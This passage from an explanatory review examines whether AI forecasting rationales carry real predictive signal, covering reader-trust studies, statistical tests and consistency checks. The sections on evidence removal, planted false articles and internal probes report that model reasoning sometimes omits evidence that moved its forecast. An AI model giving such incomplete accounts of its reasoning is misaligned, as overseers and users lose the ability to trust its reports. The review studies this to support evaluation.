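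|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People were about as accurate overall with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages, and reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. People who read the passages, which let them check the facts, did no worse than the unaided group in those cases.

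Whether explanations or passages help readers more therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. By these figures, if readers behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, explanations would help more when the adviser was right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. Wrong explanations did less harm when readers also saw the passages, but these readers were no more accurate overall than those who saw only the passages.

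In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. They chose readers who could not easily check the answers, half of which were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The acceptance rates for wrong answers can be calculated from the study's other figures.

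| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces raised readers' acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Readers of the traces made as many correct judgments as readers of arguments for and against. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces persuade without informing and that only the two-sided arguments help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

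Only the two-sided arguments noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample, by 6 points. A difference that small could be due to chance, since each percentage is based on fewer than 100 judgments. Readers who can't solve a problem may still learn something useful from the text, but the gains here were much smaller than on the LSAT.

Readers also don't always check the parts of a rationale that they could. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning and found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

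An explanation does not always raise confidence. In Sun's experiment with about 200 people, average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7 when AI advice came without an explanation, 5.70 when it came with an explanation of the verdict, and 5.78 when it came with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty.

Readers of a forecasting rationale can check the deadline, the arithmetic, a cited article and sometimes the base rate, but not the outcome or the judgment that a failed budget vote should move the probability from 0.12 to 0.3 rather than 0.2. The LSAT result therefore gives some reason to expect readers to catch a misread deadline, but little reason to expect them to notice an exaggerated argument.

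### A forecasting experiment with 991 people

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advisers improve people's forecasts. On November 21, 2023, participants recruited online predicted six quantities for the end of that year, including a share index and the number of commercial flights in operation. The results cover 991 people, who had each exchanged at least one message with a randomly assigned AI assistant.

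One assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to start from base rates, adjust for the particular case, present evidence for and against its estimate, and often give an uncertainty interval. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, with instructions not to give forecasts. None of the assistants could search the web.

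The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true value. They trimmed extreme errors and divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors so they could average across questions. The first three columns of numbers in the table show these errors, and lower is better. The last two show how far off each GPT-4 assistant was when the researchers asked it directly for a forecast.

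| Question | Control group | Careful assistant's users | Overconfident assistant's users | Careful assistant alone | Overconfident assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
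| AI papers posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per US dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
| Average of all six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Average without the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | – | – |

Users of the careful assistant had 24% less error than the control group, and users of the overconfident one had 28% less. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups was not significant (p = 0.39), so the analysis the researchers had planned in advance did not show that good forecasting advice was better than deliberately bad advice.

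That result depends on one question, about the hash rate, or computing power, of the Bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast from users of the overconfident assistant was five orders of magnitude higher than in the other groups, and closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference (p = 0.024). The researchers removed the question after seeing the data, so this is weaker evidence than a planned test.

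Users of the overconfident assistant still did best on two of the other five questions. On the number of flights, the overconfident assistant's forecast was 46% too high and the careful assistant's was only 4% too low, but the overconfident assistant's users were more accurate. They can't simply have copied forecasts like the ones in the table. They may have adjusted what the assistant told them, or it may have given different numbers in conversation.

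A likely reason a biased adviser helped is that most people don't know the rough size of these quantities. Someone who has no idea how many aircraft are in the air can be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so an estimate that is 46% too high would be a great improvement. A single number could provide that benefit without any rationale. Schoenegger and colleagues instead suggest that much of the benefit may come from discussing numbers and uncertainty with the assistant and from the thinking this prompts, and the results fit both explanations.

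The assistants' effect on the group median was less clear. Across all six questions, the median was most accurate among users of the overconfident assistant. Without the hash rate question, the median's average error was 0.11 for the careful assistant's users, 0.15 for the control group and 0.28 for the overconfident assistant's users. On these five questions, the overconfident assistant improved typical individual forecasts but made the group median less accurate, probably because its users made similar errors that did not cancel out.

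The experiment shows that people forecast these quantities better with a strong model that would discuss forecasts than with a weak one that would not. It can't show that rationales caused the improvement, because the GPT-4 assistants also differed from the control in general ability, knowledge, how readily they gave numbers, and the text they wrote. Comparing the careful and overconfident assistants keeps the model the same, but their prompts changed both the numbers and the arguments. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' experiments, this one had no prediction-only group that received forecasts without explanations.

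The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't rule out that the weak model made the control group's forecasts worse, though its researchers think AI assistants are unlikely to do harm overall. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 three-person teams working without AI with 14 teams that could use one of four language models, on 30 questions. This design can test whether access to a model helps, though 26 teams is a small sample. It can't separate the effect of a model's rationale from the effect of its probability, because the teams with a model had access to both.

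## Tests for whether a rationale carries predictive signal

A rationale carries predictive signal if it contains information that improves a forecast's expected score beyond the baseline. Experiments with readers can show that a rationale is persuasive, but to test for predictive signal, researchers have to vary the text or the evidence and compare the resulting forecasts. Five tests do this, and a rationale can pass one and fail another.

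### Paired scores with and without the rationale

The most direct test removes the rationale and changes nothing else.

1. Collect the evidence for each question once and save it.
2. Have the model forecast from that evidence with a written rationale and again without one, running each version the same number of times.
3. Score both versions on every question and subtract one score from the other.
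4. Average the differences and calculate the standard error of that average.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends holding the rest of the scaffold fixed when removing one component. Otherwise, extra searches or averaging over more runs could produce the whole gain.

Subtracting question by question removes much of the noise, because a surprising outcome hurts both versions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between versions A and B as

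SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between their scores. If each version's average score has a standard error of 0.01 and r is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of about 0.0045. Ignoring the pairing would give 0.014.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) measured how much of the variation in experimental results (R²) each model's predictions explained at different reasoning levels. Between the lowest and highest levels, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The error bars at the lowest and highest levels overlapped, but the estimated gain was clearly above zero for GPT-6 Astra and nearly so for Opus 5.5.

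These gains suggest reasoning may help frontier models more than it helped the 32-billion-parameter forecaster in the forced-answer experiment. But the task was to predict numerical results in machine learning, and even the lowest level allowed some reasoning.

A paired test can show no gain if writing a rationale improves a model's discrimination but also makes it overconfident. Researchers can check for this by recalibrating both versions on a separate set of questions and comparing them again. Miller warns against reducing noise by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

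### How many questions a paired test needs

Let p₀ be the forecast without the rationale, p₁ the forecast with it, and o the outcome. The gain on one question is

D = (p₀ − o)² − (p₁ − o)² = p₀² − p₁² − 2o(p₀ − p₁)

Only the last term depends on the outcome. If the event's true probability is q, the standard deviation of D is therefore

s = 2|p₀ − p₁| √(q(1 − q))

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) derives this formula for comparing a forecaster with a market price. With the paper's typical gap of 0.15 between the two forecasts, s for an event with even odds is 2 × 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.15.

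Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size δ, using the usual two-sided 5% threshold for significance. The number of independent questions they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ² = 7.84 × s²/δ²

| True gain in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 440 |
| 0.01 | about 1,760 |
| 0.004 | about 11,000 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a lower figure, 1,392 questions to detect a gain of 0.01, because they test only for improvements. A two-sided test is better here because rationales can also make forecasts worse.

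Most of the experiments on prompts and retrieval were much smaller than this. With s at 0.15, a test can reliably detect only gains of 0.042 or more on 100 questions, and 0.019 or more on 500. In the Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, a 0.004 difference between two Claude Sonnet models was not significant on more than 1,100 shared questions, but a 0.009 difference between two Opus models was significant on about 1,500.

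The value of 0.15 is an assumption. If the rationale changes forecasts less, s is smaller, but so is the possible gain. In the best case, the rationale moves every forecast by d to a true probability of about one-half. The gain is then d² and the standard deviation is d, so the test needs 7.84/d² questions, which is about 350 when d is 0.15 and more than 3,100 when d is 0.05. A rationale that barely changes the forecasts is therefore hard to test, even if every change is correct.

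Running the model more often on each question reduces only part of the noise. Miller's full formula is

n = 7.84 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance of the true difference across questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs of each version, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs. In an example with 198 right-or-wrong questions, Miller finds that ten runs instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. Extra runs help less in forecasting because each event happens only once, so the randomness in its outcome remains in ω² no matter how many times the model runs.

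### Correlated questions

These sample sizes assume that every question provides independent evidence, which isn't true of many question sets. A single polling error can make the forecasts on ten questions about one election all go wrong, and one bad day on the stock market can decide hundreds of questions about share prices.

If questions come in groups of m, and score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, detecting the same gain takes 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many questions. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, so detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 6,500 questions instead of 1,760.

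The standard remedy is clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Reducing it to the size of the ordinary one would take about nine times as many questions.

This problem affects the evidence from Yuan and colleagues that rationales helped a trained corrector. Of their 1,587 test questions, 1,344 came from data series, and many of these asked about the same quantity on different dates. Their significance test resampled such questions as if they were independent, so the reported p-value of 0.0002 for the rationales' benefit is probably too small. They also gave the 243 market questions half the weight in the average. If score differences vary equally in both groups, the full set is only as informative as about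 820 equally weighted questions.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups, and that many benchmarks draw on only two to ten sources. A forecasting test drawn from three elections has the same problem, even if it contains a thousand questions. Adding a fourth election would help more than adding another hundred questions about the first three.

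### Equal-length text with the wrong content

A model might forecast better after writing two pages because the extra text lets it do more computation, whatever the pages contain. To test this, researchers can replace each rationale with one of the same length from another question and have the model answer immediately after it. If the content matters, the question's own rationale should lead to better scores than the substitute.

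Even meaningless text can affect the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) inserted filler with no information about the problem before the answers of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. On average across the paper's synthetic tasks, the model was more accurate with filler than when it answered immediately, but less accurate than with real reasoning. The benefit varied by task and among the 17 kinds of filler, and there was none on arithmetic. Some kinds seemed to work by changing the model's general behaviour rather than by allowing extra computation.

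A replacement text can also do harm, so the test needs a version with no text at all. Consider these invented scores.

| Text before the answer | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.180 |
| Rationale from another question | 0.200 |
| The question's own rationale | 0.178 |

The rationale improved on the result with no text by only 0.002. The other 0.020 of the 0.022 difference between the last two rows arose because the wrong text made forecasts worse, so comparing only those rows would overstate the rationale's value.

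If the replacement rationale ends with "about 5%", the model may copy the number, so researchers should delete any stated probabilities. It is also safer to take the replacement from an unrelated topic with a similar base rate, because a rationale about another decision by the same minister may contain useful facts.

Asking the model for longer or shorter rationales is a poor test. A request for more length also changes the content, so any difference in accuracy could come from either the length or the content. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) explains this problem and argues that content matters and length does not.

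The same kind of control works for news articles. When Lu and Zhang tested how slanted articles affect forecasts, they also gave the model five balanced articles on each question and subtracted the effect of those, because adding any relevant document might move the forecast.

### What a second forecaster can learn from the text

To test whether a rationale adds anything to the probability it accompanies, researchers can give a second forecaster the base rate, then the probability, then the rationale, and score its forecast after each step. The improvement after the last step measures what the rationale adds.

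The second forecaster can be a regression. Let b be the base rate and p the stated probability, and let t be a measurement of the text, such as a rating of how well its evidence supports the forecast. The distance between the forecast and the base rate, in log-odds, is d = logit(p) − logit(b). The regression is

logit P(o = 1) = β₀ + β₁ logit(b) + β₂d + β₃t + β₄td

The first stage uses only the terms with β₀ and β₁, the second adds β₂, and the third adds β₃ and β₄. Researchers should estimate the coefficients on one set of questions and compare the scores on another, since extra terms always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them.

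Of the two text coefficients, β₃ measures whether the text indicates that the probability should be higher or lower, and β₄ measures whether it indicates how far to trust the forecaster's departure from the base rate. Ratings of general quality, such as the Explanation Quality Markers, don't indicate whether yes or no is more likely, so a regression without β₄ could miss their value completely.

For example, suppose the base rate is 0.12 and the forecast is 0.5. Let t be 1 for a well-supported rationale and 0 for a thin one, and let β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.4, β₄ = 0.5 and the other coefficients be zero. The regression gives a probability of 0.45 when the rationale is well supported and 0.23 when it is thin. In this example, how well the rationale is supported determines how far a reader should move from the base rate toward the forecast.

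The second forecaster can also be a language model that reads the whole text, like the corrector that Yuan and colleagues trained. The result then depends on how well the model uses the text, so a finding of no gain could mean either that the text contains no signal or that the model failed to use it. Their small trained model lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, while an untrained GPT-5.1 given the same forecasts and rationales lowered it by 5.8%, though this difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

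If a rationale reports news, researchers can add a stage in which the second forecaster sees the retrieved articles without the analysis, to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the arguments. The second forecaster must not know the outcomes from training or be able to search for them, since this leakage would distort the results of every stage.

A rationale can fail the staged test even if it produced the forecast. In the earlier example of a treaty that must pass three votes, once the second forecaster has the correct 0.51, the arithmetic behind it adds nothing. The paired test would detect the value of that rationale.

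### REV, a measure of added information

A measure called REV makes a similar comparison for one rationale at a time. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, designed it for questions with known answers. They start with a "vacuous" rationale v, a sentence that only combines the question with the answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then train two models to predict the answer y. One, g′, sees only v, and the other, g, sees v and the real rationale r. The score is

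REV = log g[r, v](y) − log g′[v](y)

where each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to y. If g′ gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.6 and g gives it 0.9, the score is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. A positive score means that the rationale adds information supporting the answer. Zero means that it adds nothing to the vacuous sentence, and a negative score means that it doesn't support the answer.

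On a set of common-sense questions, human-written rationales scored highest on REV and vacuous ones scored low. The vacuous ones scored high on two older measures, which reflect only whether a rationale helps a model predict the answer.

REV doesn't measure accuracy as it stands. It measures support for whichever answer comes with the rationale, so a detailed argument for a wrong answer can get a positive score. To measure predictive signal, researchers would have to replace y with the actual outcome o and let v state only the question, the base rate and the probability:

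Gain = log g[r, v](o) − log g′[v](o)

Averaging this gain over many resolved questions estimates how much usable information the text adds to the number. *RORA* (2024), a later measure of rationale quality, gives a version for several inputs, which would let researchers account for the retrieved articles too.

A single score is little evidence of whether a rationale helped. Suppose the stated probability is 0.3 and a second forecaster raises it to 0.4 after reading the text. The gain in score is 0.29 if the event happens and −0.15 if it doesn't. The text helped if such events happen 40% of the time, because the average gain is then about +0.02, but it misled the second forecaster if they happen 30% of the time, when the average is about −0.02.

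### Removing evidence

Reading a rationale can't show which evidence influenced the forecast. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football predictions, used a language model to label 1,456 rationales by whether they mentioned betting odds, injuries, recent form and other topics. Its documentation says that a mention doesn't show that the topic influenced the forecast. To test for influence, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the forecast and the rationale change together.

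Sarfati and colleagues did this in July 2026 with Eternis-Forecaster 8B. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. For each prompt, they averaged the stated probability over three runs. They also measured how much the reasoning text changed by comparing overlap in words and character sequences. Because a model words its reasoning differently every time, they counted only changes beyond the usual variation between runs of the original prompt.

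Changes in the forecast and the text were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.22). Removing the article shifted the forecast by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%) the text changed no more than it would have by chance. Sarfati and colleagues count these 107 as hidden influence.

The 23% is a rough estimate, because some of the 460 shifts could be due to chance. Three-run averages vary even when nobody removes anything. If single forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.065 between runs, chance alone would produce shifts above 0.05 in about 35% of comparisons, which is the share the study found. To measure this kind of noise, Lu and Zhang ran a different model of similar size twice on unchanged articles. Its forecasts moved by 0.06 on average, and 12% of its answers flipped. More runs per prompt would make a real shift easier to distinguish from noise.

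Word overlap is also a crude measure of reasoning. A model can change one decisive sentence and leave the rest alone, or reword everything without changing its argument. If two articles report the same resignation, removing one may change nothing even though the resignation determined the forecast.

### Planting false evidence

Sarfati and colleagues also added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to the evidence for each of 489 questions. A language model then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned the article.

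| Result of the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Changed the forecast, and the reasoning mentioned it | 81.2% |
| Changed the forecast, but the reasoning did not mention it | 2.5% |
| Did not sway the forecast, though the reasoning mentioned it | 14.7% |
| Neither swayed the forecast nor appeared in the reasoning | 1.6% |

The model's reasoning did not mention the false article in only 2.9% of the questions where the article changed the forecast. This count is lenient because a mention in any one of three runs was enough for the question to count as mentioning it. The rate is 3.8% when each run is counted separately.

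The rates of 23% and 2.9% are not comparable because the two experiments differ too much. An article written to mislead is likely to be conspicuous and directly relevant to the question, which would make a model more likely to discuss it. The real articles in the first experiment varied in relevance. Some of the false articles' influence may also come from the effect of adding any relevant article, which Lu and Zhang subtracted.

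### Probes of internal activity

Besides the text, the model's internal activity may also record what moved a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from this activity whether the model's answer will be right. Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, shifts in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with shifts in the stated probability, and the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 removals where the text hadn't changed, they still moved in the same direction 79% of the time.

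The probe tracked the shifts better than the text did, but comparing 0.57 with 0.22 probably exaggerates the difference, because the first figure covers both experiments and the second covers only the removals. If false articles caused larger shifts than removals did, combining the two experiments would by itself raise the correlation.

Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a lie detector. It detects a change in the model's internal estimate, but researchers can identify the cause only if they deliberately changed something in the prompt. A model that leaves an article out of its reasoning may be unable to report what influenced it, so the omission isn't necessarily a lie. Using a probe also requires access to the model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models don't have.

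### Faithful rationales and accurate forecasts

Tests that alter the evidence in a prompt measure whether the rationale reflects how the model reached its forecast, not whether the forecast is accurate. Suppose a prompt includes a market price of 0.12 for the finance minister's departure, and the model repeats that number as its forecast, then writes two pages about coalition politics. The forecast is probably accurate because the market is, but the rationale is unfaithful. Changing the price to 0.3 would change the forecast but leave most of the two pages the same.

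The false articles produced the opposite combination. On about four-fifths of the questions, the rationale cited the made-up article that had moved the forecast, so it was faithful in this respect even though the forecast had shifted on worthless evidence.

Faithfulness still helps a reader who can check the evidence. A reader who knows that a forecast rests on one article can look up the article and discard the forecast if the story is false. But if the forecast rests on a market price and the rationale discusses only coalition politics, the reader has no reason to check the price.

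### Related forecasts and the laws of probability

To score forecasts, researchers have to wait for outcomes or use old questions. They can avoid both by asking the model several logically related questions separately and checking whether the answers obey the laws of probability.

If forecasts break these laws, some other set of forecasts that obeys them will have a lower total squared error whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the minister leaving and 0.6 to the minister staying. Exactly one of these will happen, so the squared errors will add up to 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 0.5 would reduce the total to 0.50 in either case. If the two probabilities add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each reduces the total by e²/2.

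Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten such laws. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities, then correlated the average violation with the Brier score across forecasters. The table shows five of the checks. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were less accurate. The last column gives the share of cases in which OpenAI's o1-mini was at least as inconsistent as a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6.

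| Check | Law | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini violations, platform questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Rewording | Same probability for the same question | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Both events | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
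| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |

The conditional check was the most informative, but some of its correlation with the Brier score reflects general ability, because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The study covered few forecasters, and the highest of ten correlations is partly luck.

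A forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. For example, always answering 0.5 satisfies the checks for opposites, rewording and total probability. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent with one another. It improved consistency on the checks it targeted but did not reliably improve accuracy.

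Yuan and colleagues found the same when they imposed consistency on GPT-5.1's forecasts. Making the smallest changes that satisfied all the laws lowered the Brier score by 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile the forecasts itself also removed every violation, but it raised the score by 4.0%. Their corrector was slightly, though not significantly, more accurate when they trained it without a reward for consistency.

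Adjusting forecasts to be consistent with each other can make them less accurate because it passes errors from one question to another. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites (lower is better). Averaging each forecast with the one implied by its opposite would have scored about 0.152, roughly the same as the original forecasts alone, because the benefit of averaging would only have offset the worse forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites evidence that training models on forecasting outcomes works better than adjusting for consistency, and that this training also made their forecasts more consistent.

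When a system combines several models, nothing forces their probabilities to be consistent. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) collected probabilities from different models for sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so each set should total 1. The probabilities for which party would win the 2026 New York governor's election were 0.83, 0.26 and 0.24, a total of about 1.33. The probabilities for a set of outcomes about international health emergencies declared by the World Health Organization totaled 0.71.

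Newer models pass the simple checks almost every time, so those checks no longer separate good forecasters from bad ones. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on a harder version of the total-probability check, in which they had to infer an unstated cause from records in the prompt. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about 2 and 3 percentage points for a probability near 50%. The length of a model's reasoning did not predict its consistency. The most consistent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less consistent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

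Researchers can apply these checks by comparing the consistency of forecasts made with and without a rationale. They can also check whether the numbers in a rationale agree with its final forecast. In the earlier story about the finance minister, the route that starts with a 0.3 chance of failed budget talks has a probability of 0.09, and other routes add 0.03, for a total of 0.12. A rationale that gives these figures but concludes with 0.25 contradicts itself. Concluding with 0.12 would pass the check even if the initial 0.3 were a guess.

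## When to rely on an AI adviser's forecast

Most people who use an AI's forecast and written analysis to make a decision cannot run these tests. How much they should rely on the AI's probability depends mainly on whether anyone has scored the system on similar questions. A reader can make the same four requests of any adviser, but the adviser's track record determines which request matters most.

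| What to ask for | Tested system, familiar question | Tested system, unfamiliar question | Adviser with no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate and reference class | A check on the forecast | The fallback if the system's skill does not carry over | The starting point |
| Adjustment from the base rate | Accept it, corrected for past errors | Accept part of it | Accept only what the evidence supports |
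| Evidence behind the adjustment | Check the deadline and key facts | Check the main items | Check everything that moves the forecast |
| Scores on similar questions | Recent scores against the base rate and market price | Scores on the nearest type of question | Scores from a trial on short-term questions |

### How far a record carries

When a system has a good record on the kind of question being asked, the reader can start from its probability and use the analysis mainly to catch mistakes. The record should be recent, because these systems change quickly. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and concluded a year later that they were close. The record should also come from the same version of the system, since a new model or scaffold may make different errors.

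The adviser's track record also needs to come from questions closely similar to the new one. Murphy found that one model tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. A reader who knew only about the overconfidence and moved every forecast closer to 50% would have made the economic forecasts less accurate.

A good record is weaker evidence on unfamiliar questions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points out that people who predicted AI's technical progress well, often by extending trend lines, did much worse on politics and culture. Alexander reports that even top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and gives the example of a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.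 A single underestimate proves little, because one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias.

An AI adviser may have no forecasting record, as with a general chatbot given a new forecasting prompt. Good writing can't make up for the lack of a record, since longer explanations make readers more confident without helping them spot wrong answers. The base rate, adjusted only for evidence the reader can check, is a safer estimate. The reader can also create a record by giving the adviser a hundred questions that will resolve within weeks. Alexander paid the company FutureSearch $8 for one forecast, so a hundred would cost about $800 at that price.

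### From 10% to 35%

Suppose an importer asks an AI adviser whether dockworkers at a port will strike this year. The adviser finds 100 comparable contract negotiations, 10 of which led to a strike, so the base rate is 10%. It then forecasts 35%, and its analysis explains that the union has voted to authorise a strike and that talks have broken off. (All figures in this example are invented.)

The importer can start with the reference class. If it includes ports where strikes are illegal, 10% is probably too low.

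Moving from 10% to 35% multiplies the odds by (0.35/0.65) / (0.10/0.90), or about 4.8, so the evidence for the change should be nearly five times as common before strikes as before settlements. The adviser can check this in its own data. Suppose unions held such a vote in 9 of the 10 negotiations that led to a strike and in 36 of the 90 that did not. Then 9 of the 45 negotiations with a vote led to a strike, which is 20%. The vote supports a rise of 10 points, and the other 15 depend on how strongly the breakdown in talks predicts a strike.

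The adviser's record gives a separate check. Suppose it has made 200 forecasts about labour disputes in which it moved from about 10% to about 35%, and 45 of those disputes (22.5%) led to a strike. With b for the base rate, p for the forecast and f for the observed frequency, the share of the move that the outcomes supported is

w = (f − b) / (p − b) = (0.225 − 0.10) / (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.5

and the corrected forecast is

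b + w(p − b) = 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225

On those 200 disputes, constant forecasts of 10% and 35% each have a Brier score of 0.190, while a constant forecast of 22.5% has a score of 0.174. In a group like this, the uncorrected forecasts beat the base rate only if w is above one-half. Forecasts from an adviser with a w of 0.4 contain useful information, but a reader who takes them at face value would do better using the base rate.

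The correction is uncertain. With 200 independent disputes, the 95% interval for the true frequency runs from about 17% to 28%, and with 20 it would be about three times as wide.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula in InfoDelphi, a system in which several copies of a model exchange arguments. InfoDelphi's forecasts were too high when they leaned towards "yes", so the researchers set w to 0.5 for forecasts above 30% and 0.8 for the rest. Their version pulls every forecast towards 30%, which is close to the share of their questions that resolved yes. A reader who has a base rate for their own type of question should use that instead of 30%.

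"Overconfident" usually means too far from 50%, not too far from the base rate, so knowing only that an adviser is overconfident is not enough to make this correction. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) uses the same log-odds formula as Platt scaling, in which a slope below 1 indicates overconfidence and the intercept captures a general lean towards yes or no. A reader needs both numbers, because a slope of 0.5 with an intercept of zero would move the importer's 35% to 42%, even further from the base rate. With the same slope, the intercept would have to be about −0.93 to bring the forecast down to 22.5%.

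If the adviser has no scores on labour disputes, the importer doesn't know w but can test whether the decision depends on it. Values of 0.25 and 0.75 give forecasts of 16% and 29%. If a second shipping route is worth paying for whenever the chance of a strike is above 15%, the importer would pay for it at either value.

### What a rationale offers besides accuracy

A rationale may show that the forecast answers a different question from the reader's. Alexander wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, and made the question precise by asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would fall by half by 2040. The system gave 7% and cited 212 sources. One of its four reasons was that the US does not routinely count colds, so a fall by half would be hard to demonstrate even if it happened. The 7% may therefore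 leave out some futures in which the project succeeds but nobody can prove it. A philanthropist would want to include those futures, and could not tell from the number alone that they might be missing. A human superforecaster also noticed an ambiguity in the wording and gave 5–10%, depending on how to read it.

A rationale can also expose a misleading source. In one example from Li, Tao and colleagues, copies of a model all read the same articles and relied on the same misleading document, and their forecast had a Brier score of 0.46. When the researchers gave each copy some articles that the others lacked, one copy read the situation differently. The others then saw its argument and the articles it cited, and the score was 0.07. A bare probability would have shown that this copy disagreed, but not why. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this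 happens.

Readers can use a rationale to update a forecast when the facts change. If the importer knows that 15 of the 25 points depend on the breakdown in talks, they can lower the estimate as soon as talks resume. This advantage is smaller with AI advisers than with human ones, because a system that needs only five minutes can forecast again.

Written reasons also make advice easier to review. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes placing AI evaluators inside the leading AI companies to forecast disasters. High probabilities would trigger regulation. The evaluators would output only their probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators to review. If a forecast forced a company to stop work, a reviewer could check the explanation for a misread test result. The reviewer could still miss the real reason for the forecast,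 because the model's explanation may omit it.

### When the number is enough

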